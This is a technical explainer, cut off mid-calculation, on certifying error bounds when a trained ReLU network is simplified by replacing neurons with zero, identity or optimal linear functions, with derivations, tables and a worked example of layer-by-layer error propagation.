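# Certified error bounds for simplifying a trained ReLU network by replacing neurons with identity, zero or linear functions

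## ReLU networks and how a neuron can be removed

Certified simplification makes a trained neural network smaller and proves a limit on how much the smaller network's outputs can differ from the original's. The method replaces the nonlinear step of some neurons with a simpler function (zero, the identity or a straight line), merges those neurons into the next layer, and adds up the errors the replacements cause. Lahav and Katz (2021) present the method and prove the limit in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*. Smaller networks are most useful where memory or battery power is limited, as on a phone or a small aircraft, and they are also easier to analyse mathematically.

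### Neurons, layers and the input domain

A feedforward network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its neurons are arranged in layers, and values pass from the input layer through the hidden layers to the output layer. A neuron in a hidden layer multiplies each value it receives by the weight of that connection, adds up the products, and adds a constant called its bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, z. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function to z. In a ReLU network, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Output neurons usually output z directly. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

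Take a neuron with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and bias 0.5. Its pre-activation is

z = 0.5 + 2x₁ − x₂.

For the input (0.5, 1), this comes to 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5, and the neuron outputs 0.5. For (−0.5, 1), it is 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −1.5, and the neuron outputs 0. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) writes a whole hidden layer in the same way, as max(0, Wx + b), where the matrix W has one row of weights per neuron and the vector b holds the biases.

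A network can accept any numbers, but in use its inputs have limits. A pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 1, and a distance sensor has a maximum reading. The input domain is the set of inputs for which someone wants a guarantee, usually a box that gives each input a lowest and a highest value. If both inputs of the neuron above lie between −1 and 1, its pre-activation lies between −2.5 and 3.5, so the ReLU changes it for some inputs and not others. If the bias is 4 instead of 0.5, the pre-activation lies between 1 and 7, so the neuron outputs z for every input in the box. Such a neuron is called stable, and removing its ReLU introduces no error on that box.

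That claim depends on the domain. At the input (−3, 0), outside the box, the same neuron has z = −2, and removing its ReLU would change its output from 0 to −2. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) defines two networks as locally equivalent on a domain if they give the same output for every input in it.

### Folding a linear neuron into the next layer

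Suppose that a neuron v has no ReLU, so that its output is just its weighted sum:

v = bᵥ + Σ cᵢxᵢ.

Here the xᵢ are the values that v receives and the cᵢ are its weights. A neuron u in the next layer receives v with weight w, and also receives the outputs yⱼ of the other neurons in v's layer. Before any ReLU of its own, u computes

u = bᵤ + w·v + Σ dⱼyⱼ.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

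u = (bᵤ + w·bᵥ) + Σ (w·cᵢ)xᵢ + Σ dⱼyⱼ.

The expression for u no longer contains v. Instead, u has a new bias and a direct connection to each xᵢ, with weight w·cᵢ. Once the same substitution is done for every neuron that v feeds, v has no outgoing connections and can be deleted. This procedure, called folding, changes no output in exact arithmetic for any input, inside or outside the domain, because the old and new expressions for u are algebraically equal.

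For example, let v = 4 + 2x₁ − x₂, the stable neuron from before with its ReLU removed, and let u = 1 + 3v − 2y. Substituting for v gives u = 13 + 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 2y. At the input (0.5, 1), v equals 4, so the original formula gives 1 + 12 − 2y. The folded formula gives 13 + 3 − 3 − 2y, and both equal 13 − 2y.

(Some of the literature uses the word more narrowly. Serra and colleagues reserve "folding" for the removal of an entire layer, by joining the layer before it directly to the layer after it. The algebra is the same substitution, carried out for all the neurons of the layer together.)

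The substitution fails when the ReLU outputs zero for some inputs and a positive value for others. With the bias of 0.5 again and x₂ held at 0, the neuron outputs max(0, 0.5 + 2x₁), which is flat for x₁ below −0.25 and rises with slope 2 above it. A weighted sum has the same slope in x₁ everywhere, so direct weights from x₁ and x₂ to u cannot reproduce the bend. Removing the neuron therefore takes two steps. Lahav and Katz describe them in *Network Simplification*, the slides for their conference talk, as converting the activation into a linear function and then merging consecutive linear layers.

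The first step can replace the ReLU with any linear function az + b. The neuron then outputs a·(bᵥ + Σ cᵢxᵢ) + b, which is again a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights a·cᵢ and bias a·bᵥ + b. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives the identity, and setting a = b = 0 gives the zero function. All of the error in the simplified network comes from this replacement, because folding the neuron into the next layer afterwards doesn't change the network's output. With the bias of 0.5, replacing the ReLU with the identity changes the neuron's output at the input (−0.5, 1) from 0 to −1.5, which changes the weighted sum of a next-layer neuron that receives it with weight 3 by −4.5.

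### What folding saves

Folding often doesn't reduce the computation a network needs, even though it leaves fewer neurons, because of the direct connections it adds.

Lahav and Katz ran their experiments on aircraft collision avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. In a layer between two other hidden layers, each neuron has 50 incoming and 50 outgoing weights, so folding it removes 100 weights. But folding may also require a direct connection from every neuron in the previous layer to every neuron in the next, which can add as many as 50 × 50 = 2,500 weights. The first folded neuron can create all of these connections. Later ones then add no new connections, because their products w·cᵢ are added to the existing direct weights. If all 2,500 connections are needed, folding 25 neurons leaves the total number of weights unchanged, and folding more reduces it.

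A neuron replaced by zero, by contrast, passes nothing on, so it needs no direct connections and all 100 of its weights disappear. The table gives the change in the number of weights for such a layer, assuming every possible direct connection is needed.

| Neurons removed from the layer | Replaced by the identity or a sloped line, then folded | Replaced by zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2,300 | −200 |
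| 10 | +1,500 | −1,000 |
| 25 | 0 | −2,500 |
| 40 | −1,500 | −4,000 |

Folding k neurons removes k(q + n) weights and adds at most qn, where q and n are the numbers of neurons in the layers before and after. It therefore reduces the number of weights when k is larger than qn/(q + n). The last hidden layer of the aircraft networks feeds only five outputs, so folding five neurons is enough (275 weights removed against at most 250 added). Deleting zero-replaced neurons in the neighbouring layers also lowers this threshold, because it makes q and n smaller.

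Direct connections also cause a practical problem because they skip a layer, and many tools expect each layer to feed only the next one. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, avoid this by replacing the always-on neurons of a layer with a smaller set of always-on neurons, one for each neuron in the next layer. Their worked example has two inputs between −1 and 1, five hidden neurons and two outputs. One hidden neuron is always off and is removed. Three are always on, and together they contribute x₁ − x₂ + 1 to the first output and 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 to the second. Two new neurons can compute these sums. The first sum can be as low as −1, and a ReLU would turn negative values into 0, so Zhong and colleagues add 1 to that neuron's bias and subtract it again at the output. The reduced network has three hidden neurons instead of five and gives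 the same outputs for all inputs in this range.

The trick works well near a small output layer. In the middle of a 50-50-50 stack, it doesn't reduce the number of neurons, because up to 50 always-on neurons would be replaced by 50 new ones. Keeping each linear neuron and skipping only its ReLU then takes less computation, though it saves almost no arithmetic compared with the original network.

The number of neurons removed is thus a poor measure of saved computation, and a result given as a percentage of neurons removed should also state the number of weights before and after. The neuron count is a better measure when a trained network is built into a larger optimisation problem. Engineers commonly give each ReLU in such a problem its own yes-or-no variable, and Plate and colleagues note that solving time typically grows exponentially with the number of these variables. A ReLU that has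 become linear needs no variable, whatever happens to the weights. Their method makes nearly stable neurons stable and merges similar ones. On a design problem from chemical engineering, it cut computing time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference. They caution that treating a nearly stable neuron as linear is an approximation that can reduce accuracy.

### Why test accuracy is not enough

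Most work on shrinking networks is called pruning and comes with no guarantee. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, which is to delete the weights or neurons that score lowest on some measure of importance, retrain what is left, and repeat for as long as accuracy on a test set holds up. The simplest measure is the size of a weight. Networks pruned this way often keep their test accuracy after losing most of their weights.

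But a test set is a finite sample, so a pruned network that matches the original's accuracy on it may still behave differently on other inputs. Liebenwein and colleagues measured how far they could prune an image classifier before its accuracy fell more than half a percentage point below the unpruned network's. For ResNet18, a standard network, on the ImageNet photographs, they could remove 85.8% of the weights when they judged by ordinary test images, but only 63.6% when they judged by images with added noise, blur and similar damage. The gap varied a lot between networks. It was only about two percentage points for WRN16-8, while a small ResNet20 could tolerate almost no pruning under some kinds of noise. Pruned networks stayed closer to the original networks than separately trained ones did, but ordinary test accuracy did not reveal which would stay accurate on damaged images.

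Equal accuracy can hide changes even on the test set, because a newly wrong answer cancels out a newly right one. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes flips and found them in compressed language models whose accuracy had barely changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 published comparisons of a compressed language model with its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but still got different questions right in 128 of those 145. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) also raises the possibility that a small overall loss of accuracy falls on only a few classes of image.

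A certified error bound matters more for a controller that advises an aircraft to turn than for software that organizes a photo album. The controller's designers may have spent a long time checking the original network and would like the results to hold for the smaller one too.

A certified bound is a limit proven for every input in the domain. Here it limits the deviation, which is the simplified network's output minus the original's for the same input. If the certified limit on an output is 0.02, the simplification changes that output by at most 0.02 for any input in the domain. Running examples can't establish such a limit because a box contains infinitely many inputs, so the proof has to reason about whole ranges of values at once. The bound compares the simplified network only with the original, so if the original gives a bad answer, the simplified one may give nearly the same bad answer.

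Singh also uses the word "certify", but in a weaker sense. It means setting a margin in advance, say two percentage points of accuracy, and running enough questions for a statistical test to conclude that the difference lies within that margin. This is much better than comparing two accuracies by eye, but it only covers average accuracy, and the test has a 5% error rate. Individual answers can still change completely.

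The certified approach began with removing neurons whose output is always 0. *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues, 2019; NASA Formal Methods Symposium, 2020) searches for these neurons with a verification engine, a program that either proves a property of a network for all inputs in a domain or finds a counterexample. Deleting them doesn't change the network's output, so no retraining is needed. Pruning by weight size can miss such neurons. In the paper's example, two neurons always have the same value and a third subtracts one from the other, so the third always outputs 0. All the weights have the same size, so comparing them doesn't show which neuron can be removed.

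Gokulanathan and colleagues ended with a plan for simplifications that would change the output, using verification to keep the change within acceptable limits. Katz, one of the five authors, pursued this with Lahav in the 2021 paper. Lahav and Katz also remove neurons that are always on, and they use a linear function in place of a ReLU that switches on and off within the domain, provided that the error at that neuron stays below a threshold the user chooses. Several such replacements made together affect each other's inputs. In an appendix, they propagate the separate errors through the layers to bound the error at the output.

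## The error made by replacing one neuron

Replacing a neuron's ReLU changes its output by an amount that depends on the pre-activation z. To bound that amount for every input in the domain, Lahav and Katz use an optimisation solver to compute a proven lower limit l and a proven upper limit u on z for each neuron. The interval [l, u] is the neuron's range. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the neuron is stable and needs no error bound. The harder case is a neuron with l negative and u positive, whose ReLU switches on and off within the domain.

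For a replacement function g, the local error ε is the largest gap between g and the ReLU anywhere in the range:

ε = max |ReLU(z) − g(z)| over l ≤ z ≤ u.

This is a worst case. Most inputs change the neuron's output by less, and some don't change it at all.

### Zero and the identity

If the zero function replaces the ReLU, the gap is ReLU(z), which is 0 for negative z and z for positive z. The gap is largest at the top of the range, where z = u, so the local error is u.

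If the identity replaces the ReLU, the gap is 0 for positive z and −z for negative z. The gap is largest at z = l, the bottom of the range, so the local error is −l, which is positive because l is negative.

The neuron z = 0.5 + 2x₁ − x₂ from the previous section has the range [l, u] = [−2.5, 3.5] when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Replacing it with zero gives a local error of 3.5, and replacing it with the identity gives 2.5. Both errors are large compared with the neuron's greatest output of 3.5. Zero is accurate only when u is small, and the identity only when l is close to 0. Each error depends on only one end of the range, so a poor estimate of l does not affect the error for zero.

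### Deriving the best line

Now let the replacement be a line az + b. The line minus the ReLU is az + b for negative z and (a − 1)z + b for positive z. Both pieces are straight, so each has its highest and lowest values at its ends. The largest gap must therefore occur at l, 0 or u, where the line minus the ReLU equals

- al + b at z = l,
- b at z = 0,
- (a − 1)u + b at z = u.

The ReLU bends upward at 0. A line that fits it well passes above the bend and below the graph at both ends of the range. Raising the line improves the fit at the ends and worsens it at the bend, which suggests looking for the line whose three gaps have the same size:

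al + b = −ε, b = ε, (a − 1)u + b = −ε.

The middle equation makes the intercept equal to the error. Substituting b = ε into the other two gives −al = 2ε and (1 − a)u = 2ε. Hence −al = (1 − a)u, and solving for a gives

a = u/(u − l) and ε = b = −lu/(2(u − l)).

For the range [−2.5, 3.5], the line has a slope of about 0.583 and an error of about 0.729, less than a third of the identity's 2.5. At the input (−0.5, 1), the line's output is about 0.146 too low, compared with 1.5 for the identity.

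### Why no other line does better

Equal gaps don't by themselves prove that the line is the best one. To prove it, change the slope by Δa and the intercept by Δb, where both changes can be of any size. The gaps become

- −ε + Δa·l + Δb at z = l,
- ε + Δb at z = 0,
- −ε + Δa·u + Δb at z = u.

Suppose that none of these gaps is larger than ε in size. The gap at 0 then requires Δb ≤ 0. The gap at l requires Δa·l ≥ −Δb ≥ 0, so Δa ≤ 0 because l is negative. The gap at u requires Δa·u ≥ −Δb ≥ 0, so Δa ≥ 0 because u is positive. Hence Δa = 0, and the condition at l reduces to Δb ≥ 0, so Δb = 0 as well. Every other line therefore has a gap larger than ε at one or more of the three points, so the best line is optimal and unique.

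Lahav and Katz give a shorter proof in Appendix A. The best line must pass below the ReLU's graph at l and u and above it at 0, since otherwise an easy adjustment would reduce the error. They can therefore drop the absolute values and minimise the largest of three terms, −al − b, b and (1 − a)u − b. They state the solution, note that it makes the three terms equal, and assert that any small change to a or b increases one of them. They don't prove this assertion, but it follows from the inequalities above. Considering only small changes is enough because the largest of several linear expressions is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of a and b, and any local minimum of a convex function is also its global minimum.

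The result is a special case of a theorem about convex functions. Damelin, Ragozin and Werman (2018), in *On best uniform affine approximants of convex or concave real valued functions*, prove that the best line for a convex function on an interval lies halfway between two parallel lines, the chord joining the ends of the graph and the line that touches the graph from below. For the ReLU, the chord runs from (l, 0) to (u, u) with slope u/(u − l), and the lower line touches the graph at the origin. The vertical distance between them is −lu/(u − l), so the largest error of the best line is half of that, which is ε again.

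Damelin and colleagues relate their theorem to a classical one by Chebyshev. Under Chebyshev's theorem, a line is the best approximation exactly when its error reaches its maximum size at three points, with the sign alternating from one point to the next. Here those points are l, 0 and u.

### How large the best line's error is

The table compares the local errors for two ranges. In the second, the neuron is almost always on.

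| Range | Zero | Identity | Best line | Slope of the best line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 3] | 3 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| [−0.1, 1.9] | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |

In both rows, the best line's error is less than half the identity's, and a simple argument shows how far this holds in general. Let m be the smaller of |l| and u, and M the larger. The error formula becomes

ε = mM/(2(m + M)) = (m/2) · M/(m + M).

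The fraction M/(m + M) equals 1/2 when m and M are equal, and approaches 1 as M grows, so the error is at least m/4 and less than m/2. The better of zero and the identity has a local error of m, so the best line reduces that error by a factor of between two and four. The gain is greatest when the neuron's range is symmetric around 0. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) works through the range [−1, 1], where the line has slope 0.5 and error 0.25, a quarter of m.

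The best line has the smallest worst-case error, but its average error can be larger than the identity's. The identity is exact for every positive z, while the best line meets the ReLU at only two points, l/2 and u/2. If z is uniformly distributed over [−0.1, 1.9], the identity's average error is 0.0025, because 95% of the values are positive and cause no error. The best line's average error is about 0.024, nearly ten times as large. A certified bound has to cover the worst input, so it uses the worst-case errors from the table, 0.0475 for the best line and 0.1 for the identity, not these averages.

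### Other slopes and intercepts

The intercept halves the best line's error. A line through the origin, az, with a slope between 0 and 1, has no gap at 0, a gap of −al at the bottom of the range and a gap of (1 − a)u at the top. Raising the slope increases the gap at the bottom and reduces the gap at the top, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens at a = u/(u − l), the slope of the best line, and the error is then −lu/(u − l), or 2ε. On [−1, 3], the best line through the origin is 0.75z, with an error of 0.75. Adding 0.375 to it gives the best line, which has an error of 0.375.

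The same method works for any slope. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, describe the general procedure. They first fix a slope a, subtract az from the function, and find the highest and lowest values of what remains. The best intercept is the midpoint of those two values, and the error is half the distance between them. They then choose the slope that minimizes this distance. They apply the procedure to a staircase function that rounds its input and clips values that are too low or too high. When the input range crosses a step, no line has an error below 0.5, because the function jumps by 1 there. The ReLU has no jump, so its error approaches 0 as l or u approaches 0.

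For a slope a between 0 and 1, subtracting az from the ReLU leaves −al at z = l, 0 at z = 0 and (1 − a)u at z = u. With the best intercept, the local error is half the larger of −al and (1 − a)u. Setting a = 0 gives a flat line at height u/2 with an error of u/2, half the error of the zero function. The flat line saves as many weights as zero does, because a neuron with constant output needs no incoming connections and its output can be added to the next layer's biases. Similarly, setting a = 1 gives the identity raised by −l/2, which has half the identity's error.

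Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, found the best line by minimising an area. To prove that small changes to an image don't change a network's answer, they enclosed the ReLU's graph in a parallelogram with vertical sides at l and u. If the other two sides have slope a, the height of each vertical side is (1 − a)u for slopes up to u/(u − l) and −al for steeper slopes. The height falls as a rises to u/(u − l) and grows after that, so it is smallest at a = u/(u − l). The area is the height times the fixed width u − l, so the same slope minimises the area. A line through the middle of the parallelogram has a local error of half the height, so minimising the area also minimises the local error.

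The formula is now standard in tools that verify neural networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, use the two parallel lines as upper and lower bounds on a switching ReLU. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) and Debbas and colleagues use the best line plus or minus its error. These methods keep the original ReLU and use the lines to bound its output, whereas Lahav and Katz replace the ReLU with the line.

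### Errors that are too low and errors that are too high

The local error measures how far the replacement's output is from the ReLU's, but not in which direction. The signed error is the replacement's output minus the ReLU's, so it is negative when the replacement's output is too low.

| Replacement | Signed error | On [−1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | from −u to 0 | from −3 to 0 |
| Identity | from l to 0 | from −1 to 0 |
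| Best line | from −ε to ε | from −0.375 to 0.375 |
| Best line through the origin | from −2ε to 0 | from −0.75 to 0 |

Replacing a neuron with zero or the identity never overestimates its output, because ReLU(z) is the larger of 0 and z. The best line overestimates it for z between l/2 and u/2, which is exactly half of the range from l to u, and underestimates it below l/2 and above u/2.

The best line's maximum error occurs at z = 0, where the line is too high, and equally at l and u, where it is too low, as Lahav and Katz show in the appendix to their 2021 paper. Their main text is slightly misleading because it mentions only the maximum at z = 0. A bound that allowed only for the error at 0 would fail for some inputs.

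In Appendix B, Lahav and Katz separately bound how far a replacement's output can fall below the original neuron's and how far it can rise above it. Zero and the identity can only make the output too low, by at most ε, while a linear function can make it too low or too high by up to ε. Tracking the two directions separately can tighten the final bound, because a negative weight in the next layer turns an output that is too low into a weighted sum that is too high.

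### The threshold test

The user sets a threshold t for the local error. A neuron that switches on and off qualifies for replacement if −lu/(2(u − l)) is at most t. Lahav and Katz call such a neuron relaxed-redundant. Once the neuron's range is known, this test takes a few arithmetic operations, whereas proving that a neuron is stable can require a slow run of a verification engine.

Because the error lies between m/4 and m/2, where m is the smaller of |l| and u, a neuron always passes if m is at most 2t and always fails if m is more than 4t. Between these values, the result also depends on the larger of |l| and u. With t = 0.01, a neuron with the range [−0.03, 0.03] passes with an error of 0.0075, but one with the range [−0.03, 5] fails with an error of about 0.015.

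The test therefore accepts only neurons that are close to stable. At a threshold of 0.01, one end of the range must lie within 0.04 of zero, and both neurons in the table of local errors fail the test. The test still accepts more neurons with the best line than with the identity, which would need l to be at least −0.01.

### Local error and the effect on the output

A small local error can cause a much larger change in the network's output. If a neuron with a local error of 0.001 feeds an output through a weight of 1,000, replacing the neuron can change that output by 1.

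A large local error can also have no effect. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z ranges over [−1, 1], and the neuron feeds one neuron in the next layer, with weight 1 and bias 0. The second neuron outputs max(0, max(0, z)) = max(0, z). Replacing the first ReLU with the identity has a local error of 1, but the second neuron still outputs max(0, z) because its own ReLU removes the negative values. The best line has a local error of only 0.25, but it raises the second neuron's output at z = 0 from 0 to 0.25.

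Lahav and Katz warn that minimising the error at one neuron does not necessarily minimise the error at the output. They call a neuron like the one in the example forward-redundant, meaning that replacing it changes some of the following layers but leaves a later layer, and everything after it, exactly as before. Detecting this requires a verification query that compares two copies of the network, which takes much more computation than the threshold test.

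The threshold test also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). But the range [−0.03, 0.03] becomes [−0.3, 0.3], and the local error rises from 0.0075 to 0.075. The neuron now fails the test at t = 0.01, although replacing it would change the next layer by the same amount as before the rescaling. Two networks that give identical outputs can therefore have different neurons replaced at the same threshold.

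For these reasons, Lahav and Katz also set a limit on the error of the whole network. They propose removing the neurons with the smallest local errors first, recomputing a bound on the output error after each removal, and stopping when that bound reaches the limit.

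## How the errors add up from layer to layer

When a network contains several replaced neurons, their errors combine. Each replaced neuron sends slightly wrong values to the next layer, where other neurons, some of which may also have been replaced, multiply those values by weights, add them together and pass the result on. In Appendix B of their 2021 paper, Lahav and Katz start at the inputs, where there is no error, and work through to the outputs, calculating how far each layer's values can differ from the original network's.

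### A small network to follow

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, three neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second:

z₁ = x + 0.9, z₂ = x − 0.8, z₃ = −x, with hᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ)

q₁ = h₁ − 2h₂, q₂ = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

y = ReLU(q₁) − ReLU(q₂)

The range of z₁ is [−0.1, 1.9], so the first neuron is nearly always on. Replacing its ReLU with the identity gives a local error of 0.1. The range of z₂ is [−1.8, 0.2], so the second neuron is nearly always off, and replacing it with zero gives a local error of 0.2. The third neuron keeps its ReLU for now.

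At x = 1, the first-layer outputs of the original network are 1.9, 0.2 and 0, so q₁ = 1.5, q₂ = 2.1 and y = −0.6. In the simplified network, the second neuron outputs 0 instead of 0.2. This raises q₁ by 0.4, because q₁ receives that neuron's output with weight −2, and lowers q₂ by 0.2, so both become 1.9. Since y subtracts q₂ from q₁, both changes raise y, which goes from −0.6 to 0. A change of 0.2 at one neuron has therefore changed the output by 0.6.

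### From one layer's outputs to the next layer's sums

Let a bar mark values in the simplified network, so that z̄ and h̄ correspond to z and h in the original. Suppose that, for every input in the domain, the output of each neuron k in some layer satisfies

hₖ − e⁻ₖ ≤ h̄ₖ ≤ hₖ + e⁺ₖ.

The neuron's output can fall below the original value by at most the lower error e⁻ₖ and rise above it by at most the upper error e⁺ₖ, where both errors are nonnegative.

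A neuron in the next layer computes z = b + Σ wₖhₖ in the original network and z̄ = b + Σ wₖh̄ₖ in the simplified one. Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels the bias:

z̄ − z = Σ wₖ(h̄ₖ − hₖ).

If wₖ is positive, its term lies between −wₖe⁻ₖ and wₖe⁺ₖ. A negative weight swaps the two directions, so its term lies between −|wₖ|e⁺ₖ and |wₖ|e⁻ₖ. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends separately gives the incoming error, A below and B above:

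A = Σ wₖe⁻ₖ (over positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|e⁺ₖ (over negative weights)

B = Σ wₖe⁺ₖ (over positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|e⁻ₖ (over negative weights)

The neuron's pre-activation in the simplified network therefore lies between z − A and z + B.

Both networks receive the same input, so the lower and upper errors of the input layer are 0. That makes A and B equal to 0 throughout the first hidden layer, and the only errors in that layer's outputs are the local errors. In the example, replacing a neuron with the identity or zero can only make its output too low:

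| First-layer output | Lower error e⁻ | Upper error e⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ (identity) | 0.1 | 0 |
| h₂ (zero) | 0.2 | 0 |
| h₃ (ReLU kept) | 0 | 0 |

The weights of q₁ are 1 and −2, so

A = 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0 = 0.1 and B = 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

All three weights of q₂ are 1, so

A = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.3 and B = 0 + 0 + 0 = 0.

Some methods stop at this point and build the error into the smaller network. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) deletes neurons and adds an interval to the next layer, wide enough to cover the error. In the example, the interval for q₁ would be [−0.4, 0.1], because the original q₁ can be at most 0.4 below and 0.1 above the simplified one. The smaller network then produces a set of values that contains the original output. This set is useful for proving properties of the original network, but some controllers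 require a single output, and their designers need to know how far the simplified network's output can deviate from the original's.

### A neuron that keeps its ReLU

If a neuron keeps its ReLU, its output error is no larger than its incoming error in either direction.

The ReLU never decreases, and its slope is never more than 1. Therefore z̄ ≥ z − A implies ReLU(z̄) ≥ ReLU(z − A) ≥ ReLU(z) − A, and z̄ ≤ z + B implies ReLU(z̄) ≤ ReLU(z + B) ≤ ReLU(z) + B. Hence e⁻ = A and e⁺ = B.

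*DeepAbstract* (2020), which shrinks networks by clustering neurons, uses a more general form of the same property. Its lemma covers any activation function f that is sub-additive, meaning that f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y). For the ReLU, this gives ReLU(z + B) ≤ ReLU(z) + ReLU(B), and ReLU(B) = B since B ≥ 0.

### A neuron with a replacement function

Now let f(z) = az + b replace the ReLU. Lahav and Katz treat zero, the identity and a sloped line as separate cases, but a single equation covers all of them:

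f(z̄) − ReLU(z) = [f(z) − ReLU(z)] + a(z̄ − z).

Suppose a neuron receives input z in the original network and z̄ in the simplified one, where a linear function f with slope a replaces its ReLU. The error in its output is f(z̄) − ReLU(z) = [f(z) − ReLU(z)] + a(z̄ − z), because the intercepts cancel in f(z̄) − f(z). The bracket is the signed local error at z, which the range [l, u] limits. The last term is the incoming error multiplied by the slope. If the incoming error lies between −A and B and the slope is 0 or more, this term lies between −aA and aB.

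Zero and the identity are the lines through the origin with slopes 0 and 1. Together with the kept ReLU, this gives the four cases of the layer-by-layer rule:

| What the neuron computes | Lower error e⁻ | Upper error e⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, as before | A | B |
| Identity | A + ε | B |
| Zero | ε | 0 |
| Line az + b, with a ≥ 0 | aA + ε | aB + ε |

Here ε is the local error of the replacement in that row. It is 0 when a stable neuron is replaced by the function it already computes (identity if always on, zero if always off).

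*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) separates the errors in a similar way for a method that replaces neurons with weighted sums of other neurons in the same layer. One term in its lemma measures the change a replacement causes when every other layer is unchanged, and another measures the changes carried over from earlier layers.

### Why the original network's ranges are enough

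Because the bracket in the equation contains z rather than z̄, a local error calculated over the original network's range remains valid even if other replacements push the neuron's input outside that range.

For example, suppose a neuron's pre-activation ranges over [0.05, 2] in the original network and has an incoming error of up to 0.1 in either direction. In the simplified network, its pre-activation can be as low as −0.05, so the neuron may no longer be always on. Replacing its ReLU with the identity still adds no local error, because the original neuron outputs z and the new one outputs z̄, which differ only by the incoming error. The original network's ranges therefore work for any combination of replacements, made in any order.

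A different way of splitting the error loses this advantage. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, replace curved activation functions with functions made of straight pieces. They first bound how much the shifted input changes the original activation function, and then add the local error at the shifted input. For a ReLU and a line, their split reads

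f(z̄) − ReLU(z) = [f(z̄) − ReLU(z̄)] + [ReLU(z̄) − ReLU(z)].

This is correct too, but the local error bound now has to hold at z̄. Their lemma assumes that both pre-activations lie in the interval over which they measure the local error. The second bracket can also be as large as the full incoming error, with no reduction for the slope of the line.

The two splits can give considerably different limits. On the range [−1, 1], the best line is 0.5z + 0.25, with a local error of 0.25. If the incoming error is at most 0.2 in each direction, the equation with z in the bracket gives a limit of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. The other split requires the wider range [−1.2, 1.2], where the same line has a local error of 0.35, and adding the full incoming error gives 0.55. The smaller limit can't be improved without knowing more about the inputs, because the error reaches 0.35 when z = 1 and z̄ = 0.8, where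 the line outputs 0.65 and the original neuron outputs 1.

Because of its slope, a replacement can also reduce the error a neuron passes on. Consider a neuron with the range [−1.8, 0.2] and an incoming error of up to 0.5 in either direction. If it keeps its ReLU, its output can be too high by 0.5, for example when z = 0.2 and z̄ = 0.7. The best line has a slope of 0.1 and a local error of 0.09, so its output error is at most 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.09 = 0.14. The output of the zero function doesn't depend on the incoming error, and it is at most 0.2 too low and never too high.

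### The limit for the example

In the small network, q₁ and q₂ keep their ReLUs, so their output errors equal the incoming errors found above: 0.1 below and 0.4 above for q₁, and 0.3 below and 0 above for q₂. The output y receives the first with weight 1 and the second with weight −1:

A = 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0 = 0.1

B = 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.7

An output neuron has no ReLU, so the bound on its incoming error is also the certified bound on its output error. The deviation ȳ − y lies in [−0.1, 0.7] for every x between −1 and 1.

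The example is small enough to calculate the deviation exactly. In the simplified network,

q̄₁ = x + 0.9 and q̄₂ = x + 0.9 + ReLU(−x).

The formula for the output changes where a ReLU in either network switches, which happens at x = −0.9, 0 and 0.8.

- For x from −1 to −0.9, the original has h₁ = h₂ = 0 and h₃ = −x, so q₁ = 0, q₂ = −x and y = x. In the simplified network, q̄₁ is 0 or negative and q̄₂ = 0.9, so ȳ = −0.9.
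- For x from −0.9 to 0, h₂ is still 0, so q₁ = x + 0.9 and q₂ = 0.9. The simplified network has the same values, and both outputs are x.
- For x from 0 to 0.8, all of these sums equal x + 0.9, so both outputs are 0.
- For x from 0.8 to 1, h₂ = x − 0.8, so q₁ = (x + 0.9) − 2(x − 0.8) = 2.5 − x and q₂ = (x + 0.9) + (x − 0.8) = 2x + 0.1. Hence y = 2.4 − 3x. The simplified network still outputs 0.

| x | Original y | Simplified ȳ | Deviation ȳ − y |
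|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.9 | x | −0.9 | falls from 0.1 to 0 |
| −0.9 to 0 | x | x | 0 |
| 0 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 2.4 − 3x | 0 | rises from 0 to 0.6 |

The true deviation ranges over [0, 0.6], inside the certified interval [−0.1, 0.7]. The certified interval is wider because the rule adds worst cases that never occur at the same input.

### Replacing the third neuron with a line

z₃ ranges over [−1, 1], so its best line is 0.5z₃ + 0.25, or 0.25 − 0.5x in terms of the input. This line has a local error of 0.25 and there is no incoming error, so h₃ now has lower and upper errors of 0.25 each.

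This neuron feeds only q₂, so the errors of q₁ remain 0.1 and 0.4. For q₂,

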